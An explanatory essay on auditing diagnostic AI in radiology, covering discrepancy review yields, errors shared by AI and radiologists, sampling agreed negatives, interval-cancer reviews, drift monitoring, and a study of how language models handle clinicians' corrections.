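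In the study by Bhatia and colleagues, two senior radiologists judged each disagreement separately, without knowing who had written the report, and a third settled any difference. They had a short description of what the AI had found and where. One scientist kept the key that linked the anonymous scans to patients, so that the trust could alert the clinical team to a serious miss. The radiologists confirmed the AI's finding in 63 of the 330 disagreements.

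### What reviewers get for their time

The number of missed diagnoses found by this kind of review varies widely. Brin and colleagues ran AI on 1,534 heart CT scans, which show part of the lungs but are not read specifically for clots. The AI's results disagreed 17 times with what a text-reading program found in the radiologists' reports. Ten were clots that the radiologist had missed, five were false alarms by the AI, and two were clots that the report mentioned but the program had overlooked.

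*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) reports almost the opposite result. The AI and the original report disagreed 546 times on 650 chest CT scans, and the adjudicating radiologist sided with the report in all but two of those disagreements. Health Imaging's *Might AI automation improve peer review?* describes a study with a result in between, which found 136 possible disagreements and 13 confirmed misses of suspicious lung lesions in 2,573 scans.

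| What the review covered | Scans | Disagreements | Reports judged wrong | Reviews per wrong report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clots on heart CT | 1,534 | 17 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Urgent CT, AI output unopened | 111,674 | 46 | 26 | 1.8 |
| Six chest conditions, NHS trust | 13,049 | 330 | 63 | 5.2 |
| Suspicious lung lesions | 2,573 | 136 | 13 | 10.5 |
| Lung nodules on chest CT | 650 | 546 | 2 | 273 |

Much of the difference comes from what counts as a disagreement. The nodule study counted cases where the AI and the radiologist differed only on a nodule's size or which lobe of the lung it was in, and 206 of the 546 disagreements concerned only nodules too minor to affect care. The other 340 may also include trivial ones, since two of the published examples of "actionable" nodules that the AI missed measured 4 and 2 millimetres, below the 6 millimetres that the paper gives as the usual limit for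 a solid nodule.

The radiologists in that study had also seen the AI's output before they signed their reports, so they could already have used whatever was right in it, whereas those in the heart study had worked without AI. The adjudicator of the nodule scans could also see the original report, which makes agreement with it more likely. I would still take the low yield seriously, because even a biased adjudicator would probably have noticed more than two errors if the reports had contained many.

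The choice of AI product also matters. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three products on 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists had read each scan, usually a trainee first and a specialist within a few days. Together, the products flagged eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed. Aidoc, the best of the three, caught six of the eight and raised 39 false alarms, so a review based on it would have needed at most 45 re-readings. The weakest product caught two and raised 105 false alarms, so a review based on it would have needed up to 107.

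*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the LungIMPACT trial, which had by far the most disagreements. The trial covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors and other primary care staff requested at five English NHS trusts. The AI and the report disagreed on 28,261 of them, or 30 percent. The team capped reviews at 1,000 for each of the common, less serious types of disagreement, so experts reviewed 26,505. At an assumed two minutes per review, that is about 880 hours of expert time.

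The experts found something that needed action in 4,994 of the cases they reviewed, and in 3,077 of those the family doctor was the one who needed to act. The abstract gives 6,750 cases instead of 4,994, but that figure seems to include the 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed. Many of the findings were presumably already in the radiologist's report, since the AI and the radiologist could both classify an X-ray as abnormal and still disagree about why.

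The 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer are a better guide to the possible benefit. For 53 of them, the AI had flagged the X-ray but the report was normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays were both flagged by the AI and reported as abnormal. A review within a day or two could have led to a diagnosis weeks earlier for some of the 53.

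It would have saved less if they then had to wait for a scan. LungIMPACT mainly tested whether moving AI-flagged X-rays to the front of the queue speeds up diagnosis. The median wait for a report fell from 47 to 34 hours, but the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the priority queue and 46 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Woznitza and colleagues suspect that hospitals lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests.

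Some confirmed misses may not justify contacting the patient. The ten clots in the heart study were all in the smaller branches of the lung arteries, and doctors disagree about how much the very smallest clots matter. In *Worthwhile or Not?*, AI re-checked routine brain MRI scans and found 63 possible aneurysms that the reports had not mentioned. Expert readers rated 14 of them as certain, 15 as likely and 34 as unlikely, and most measured between 2 and 4 millimetres. A patient who hears about a 2-millimetre "unlikely aneurysm" may get no benefit, only worry and repeat scans. A hospital therefore needs to decide in advance which misses patients should be told about.

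### Errors that no disagreement reveals

Discrepancy review can't find errors that the AI and the radiologist share. When both miss a bleed, their answers match, so the software doesn't send the case to a reviewer.

In the Stockholm study, the two radiologists and all three products cleared 3,517 of the scans, and the researchers counted these as correct without re-reading them. This is risky because the two radiologists and Aidoc all missed two of the eight bleeds, which were found only because a weaker product flagged them. A hospital that had only Aidoc would have recorded both patients as correctly cleared.

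For the same reason, the AI in the heart study had a sensitivity of 100 percent, though Brin and colleagues themselves advise treating that figure with caution. Bhatia and colleagues concluded that their radiologists missed far fewer findings than the 3 to 5 percent usually quoted. But the makers had set the AI to detect only 50 to 65 percent of cases of each condition, and nobody re-read the scans it had cleared, so the true number of misses could easily be twice the number they found.

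It is possible to estimate the hidden errors from the visible ones, if the two readers fail independently:

missed by both ≈ (found only by the AI × found only by the clinician) ÷ found by both

*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared AI with radiologists' reports for 3,316 patients with suspected lung clots. The AI alone found 60 clots, the radiologists alone found 23, and both found 634. Based on these counts, both missed an estimated two clots.

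LungIMPACT shows that this estimate can be far too low. The AI alone flagged 53 of the patients with lung cancer, the radiologist alone flagged 22, and both flagged 450, so the formula predicts that both missed two or three cancers. Follow-up found 33. These patients waited a median of 177 days for their diagnosis, the longest of any group. Some of their tumours were probably invisible on the X-ray or had not yet formed, so re-reading would not have found them. But that probably does not explain all of the roughly 30 extra cancers, because readers often find the same cases difficult.

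In a similar example from breast screening, described by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists had failed to recall 148 women with cancer. The AI would also have cleared 82 of them, so a review limited to cases where the radiologists and the AI disagreed would have missed more than half.

The remedy is to re-read a random sample of the cases that the AI and the clinician both cleared. Let *p* be the share of these agreed negatives that are really misses. The chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no miss at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance drops to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three:

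if *n* sampled cases contain no miss, the miss rate is below 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 percent confidence

A hospital that re-reads 3,000 cases that the clinician and the AI both called negative, and finds no misses, can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such cases are misses. If it finds one miss, it needs about 4,700 cases to support the same claim.

Whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on the disease. Among the 3,517 agreed negatives in Stockholm, 1 in 1,000 would mean three or four missed bleeds, on top of the 176 bleeds already known. Counting them would lower every sensitivity in the study by about 2 percent of its value, which a hospital could probably accept. In breast screening, the same figure would be weak assurance, because the interval cancer rate with AI support in MASAI was only 1.55 per 1,000 women.

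The sample also takes a long time to collect. The Stockholm hospital produced about 700 agreed negatives a month. If it re-read one in ten, it would take about three and a half years to reach 3,000. It would find misses sooner if it re-read more of the cases that scored just below the AI's threshold, but it would then need to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Some of the sample should still come from the lowest scores, because the AI's most confident misses are there.

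The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises every miss. A reviewer might find only 30 percent of what earlier readers overlooked, as in the invented example in the discussion of complementary tests. If that reviewer re-read 3,000 cases and found no misses, the result would rule out only miss rates above about 3.3 in 1,000. Adding known misses to the cases, without telling the reviewer which they are, would show how far to trust a review that finds none.

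*A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) tested a bleed-detection product on randomly selected urgent head scans from 44 hospitals in the United Kingdom. A random selection includes undisputed scans as well as disputed ones, so reviewers at least have a chance to find errors that the clinician and the AI both made.

### Waiting for the truth

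Re-reading finds only what is visible in the image. For everything else, a hospital has to wait until the disease shows itself.

Breast screening programmes review their decisions by re-examining the last mammogram of each woman who later had an interval cancer. A Swiss study, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, covered 119 such cancers. Three radiologists agreed that 37 of the mammograms, or 31 percent, had shown enough to justify further tests. A Norwegian study, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, covered 46 cancers from screening with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast. Its reviewers found obvious signs in eight cases and subtle ones in another ten.

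Such reviews are prone to hindsight bias. A faint shadow looks much more suspicious to someone who knows that a tumour appeared there a year later. The Norwegian reviewers had the later images and the biopsy results. The Swiss reviewers did not know where the cancer was, and the organisers had mixed in 90 normal mammograms. This method is better, but nearly three-quarters of the mammograms still came from women with cancer, and readers flag more when cancer is common. The Norwegian researchers cite a systematic review in which the share of interval cancers blamed on reader error ranged from 4 to 40 percent, depending on how the mammograms were reviewed.

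The label "potentially missed" can also lead people to attribute a missed cancer to the wrong step. In 15 of the 37 Swiss cases, the programme had sent the woman for further tests after that mammogram, and those tests had found no cancer. The screening readers had therefore cleared the woman in at most 22 of the 37 cases.

The AI might have helped with some of these. It gave a score of 50 or more to 19 of the 37 potentially missed cancers and to 11 of the other 82, which the reviewers could not see even in retrospect. Those 11 are 13.4 percent of the 82, and according to the manufacturer's reference data, the same share of women without cancer score that high. At this threshold, the AI therefore seems to have been no better than chance at finding the cancers that people couldn't see, though the researchers take the result as a sign that AI can detect risk where radiologists see nothing. In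 the Norwegian series, the AI marked the right place in five of the eight obvious misses and five of the ten subtle ones.

Hindsight affects AI too. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the complete test results of past hospital stays and asked what they would have decided at earlier points. In 51 percent of these decisions, the models explicitly relied on results that did not yet exist. A hospital that used a language model to review old cases would have to hide everything recorded after the decision under review.

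In emergency care, errors are usually discovered sooner, because a patient with a missed fracture or infection often comes back. Counting return visits is easy, but it leaves out patients who don't return to the same hospital. Suppose an emergency department wrongly clears 20 patients. If eight come back, seven go to another hospital and five recover unaided, the department will count only eight misses.

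Planned follow-up closes part of that gap. The hospital books a check before the patient leaves, or phones a few days later, as staff did in the 2025 Kenyan study. Unlike a review of old scans, this can also protect the patient being checked. The woman in Budapest whose wrist fracture both the radiologist and the AI missed would have benefited from an appointment a week later where someone pressed on the sore spot. Following up everyone is expensive, so a hospital could book checks for the patients at highest risk and phone a random sample of the rest. It needs the random sample to estimate how often it wrongly clears people.

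Follow-up is also a check on the reviewers' judgments. In LungIMPACT, experts found nothing to act on in 21,511 of the disputed X-rays, but doctors later diagnosed 57 lung cancers in this group, 15 percent of all the lung cancers among the disagreements the experts reviewed. Some of the tumours may not have been visible, but with the review alone, all 57 cases would have counted as settled.

### Noticing that a model is getting worse

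An AI model's accuracy can drift, meaning that it changes over time as patients, scanners or the software itself change. Each kind of evidence reveals drift at a different speed:

| Evidence | Typical delay | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases the AI flags | Hours or days | A change in patients, scanners or software, but not whether the flags are right |
| Disagreements with signed reports | Days or weeks | Errors that only one reader made |
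| Re-reading agreed negatives | Months or years | Shared errors that a reviewer can see |
| Return visits and planned follow-up | Days to months | Errors that made the patient ill soon afterwards |
| Interval cancers | Years | Slow-growing disease that everyone missed |

Measuring both the radiologists' misses and the AI's requires counting disagreements in each direction. A review like *Cross-Check QA* covers only scans that the AI flagged, so it measures the radiologists' misses. The AI's misses are among the scans that it cleared but the radiologist reported as showing disease.

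Even then, a falling disagreement rate may mean that the AI is improving or that the radiologists have started to accept whatever it says. Having some clinicians record an opinion before they see the AI's output would help distinguish the two.

When experts check only a small sample of scans, a decline in an AI product's accuracy can take months to detect. In the Moscow programme, where experts checked 80 scans a month for each product, one product missed 19 bleeds over about 15 months, or about 1.3 a month, judging by the counts from Khoruzhaya and colleagues. Suppose the programme investigated whenever the experts counted four or more misses in a month. If the product had not changed, chance alone would trigger an investigation roughly every two years. If it began missing twice as many bleeds, an investigation would start after four months on average, and until then the product would keep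 reading all the scans that nobody checked.

An unchanged model can still lose accuracy if the patients change, which some developers seem to overlook. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, ran their model silently on 23,251 emergency X-rays in Taiwan over three months. They report no drift, reasoning that the model stayed the same throughout. The model detected 89.5 percent of fracture cases in a test set of older images, but 74.5 percent in the emergency department.

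Part of that fall may come from the change in reference standard. An expert had marked the older images, while the emergency results were compared with routine reports, which also miss fractures. In 11 cases where the AI and the report disagreed, the patient had also had a CT scan, and the CT confirmed some of the fractures that only the AI had found. A hospital that monitors AI against its own reports will therefore count some correct flags as false alarms.

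Interval cancers avoid this problem, but the results come years later. The Norwegian mammograms dated from 2018 and 2019, and the radiologists reviewed them in August 2025. The Swiss mammograms dated from 2010 to 2019, and the AI could read only 119 of the 242 that the researchers gave it, because the others came from older machines. By the time such results appear, a hospital has often replaced the scanner, the software or both.

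Old cases are still useful for testing a new version of the software before the hospital switches it on, because their outcomes are already known. This can catch an update that makes the model worse, but not drift caused by new patients or scanners, since the old cases include neither.

### What happens after a correction

Review can also happen while the patient is still in hospital. A doctor may notice that the AI's advice from yesterday was wrong, tell the AI, and keep using it. Chen and colleagues tested whether the AI's advice is safe after such a correction.

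The researchers replayed 300 past cases in stages: 96 admissions to a heart department in China, 96 similar admissions in the United States, and 108 teaching cases from several specialties. At each stage, the AI saw only what was known by then and decided on tests, treatment and whether to send the patient home. When a system made its first error that needed correcting, the researchers made four copies of the case at that point, gave each different feedback, and continued them all for two more stages.

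One copy got no feedback. Another got a bare rejection of its decision and a request to reconsider. A third got a structured correction with the problem, the right action, the reasons and a list of acceptable next steps. The fourth got the same content written as ordinary prose. Clinicians then rated 150 of these errors and everything that followed, without knowing which feedback each copy had received.

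| Feedback | Error resolved at the next stage | New potential harm within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejecting the AI's advice without explanation fixed hardly more errors than saying nothing. The structured correction fixed about three times as many, and the prose version did equally well, at 72.6 percent. A button that lets a doctor overrule the AI protects the patient from that one piece of advice but, on this evidence, does little to improve the next.

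A new problem that was unrelated to the original error and could credibly cause moderate or severe harm appeared 10.5 percentage points more often after a structured correction than after a bare rejection (confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). Only 39.6 percent of cases with a structured correction ended with the error resolved, a defensible decision and no new danger.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept applying the correction after it had gone out of date, as can happen when new blood results arrive. Claims that the current evidence did not support made up 21 percent of the new problems after a structured correction and 13 percent after a bare rejection. On a rough calculation, this accounts for about a third of the difference in new harm. Faulty corrections may also have contributed. A language model had drafted the corrections, and the clinicians rated only 72 percent of them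 as valid and thought that 9 percent introduced a risk of their own.

The study design may also have caused some of the harm. The researchers replayed real records, so tests that the original doctors never ordered had no results. A system that followed a correction and ordered such a test would have had to continue without one.

It is also uncertain whether all the decisions being corrected were errors. In their final ratings, the clinicians confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 cases. Results for those 84 were similar, with 54 points more errors resolved and 11 points more new harm. In a pilot, ten clinicians who rated the same 50 decisions barely agreed on which were potentially harmful. The newest systems may also handle corrections better, because 100 of the 150 errors came from the American and teaching cases, on which the researchers ran only smaller models.

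Doctors should still correct an AI's errors. At the next stage, the decision was sound in 56 percent of cases after a structured correction and in 15 percent after a bare rejection. But a doctor who has corrected an AI should check its next few decisions at least as closely as the one that was wrong, particularly when new results come in.

Checking only the final diagnosis would miss most of the potentially harmful decisions made along the way. In 55 percent of the Chinese cases in which an AI system reached an acceptable final diagnosis, it had made at least one such decision. The most common fault was leaving out something urgent.
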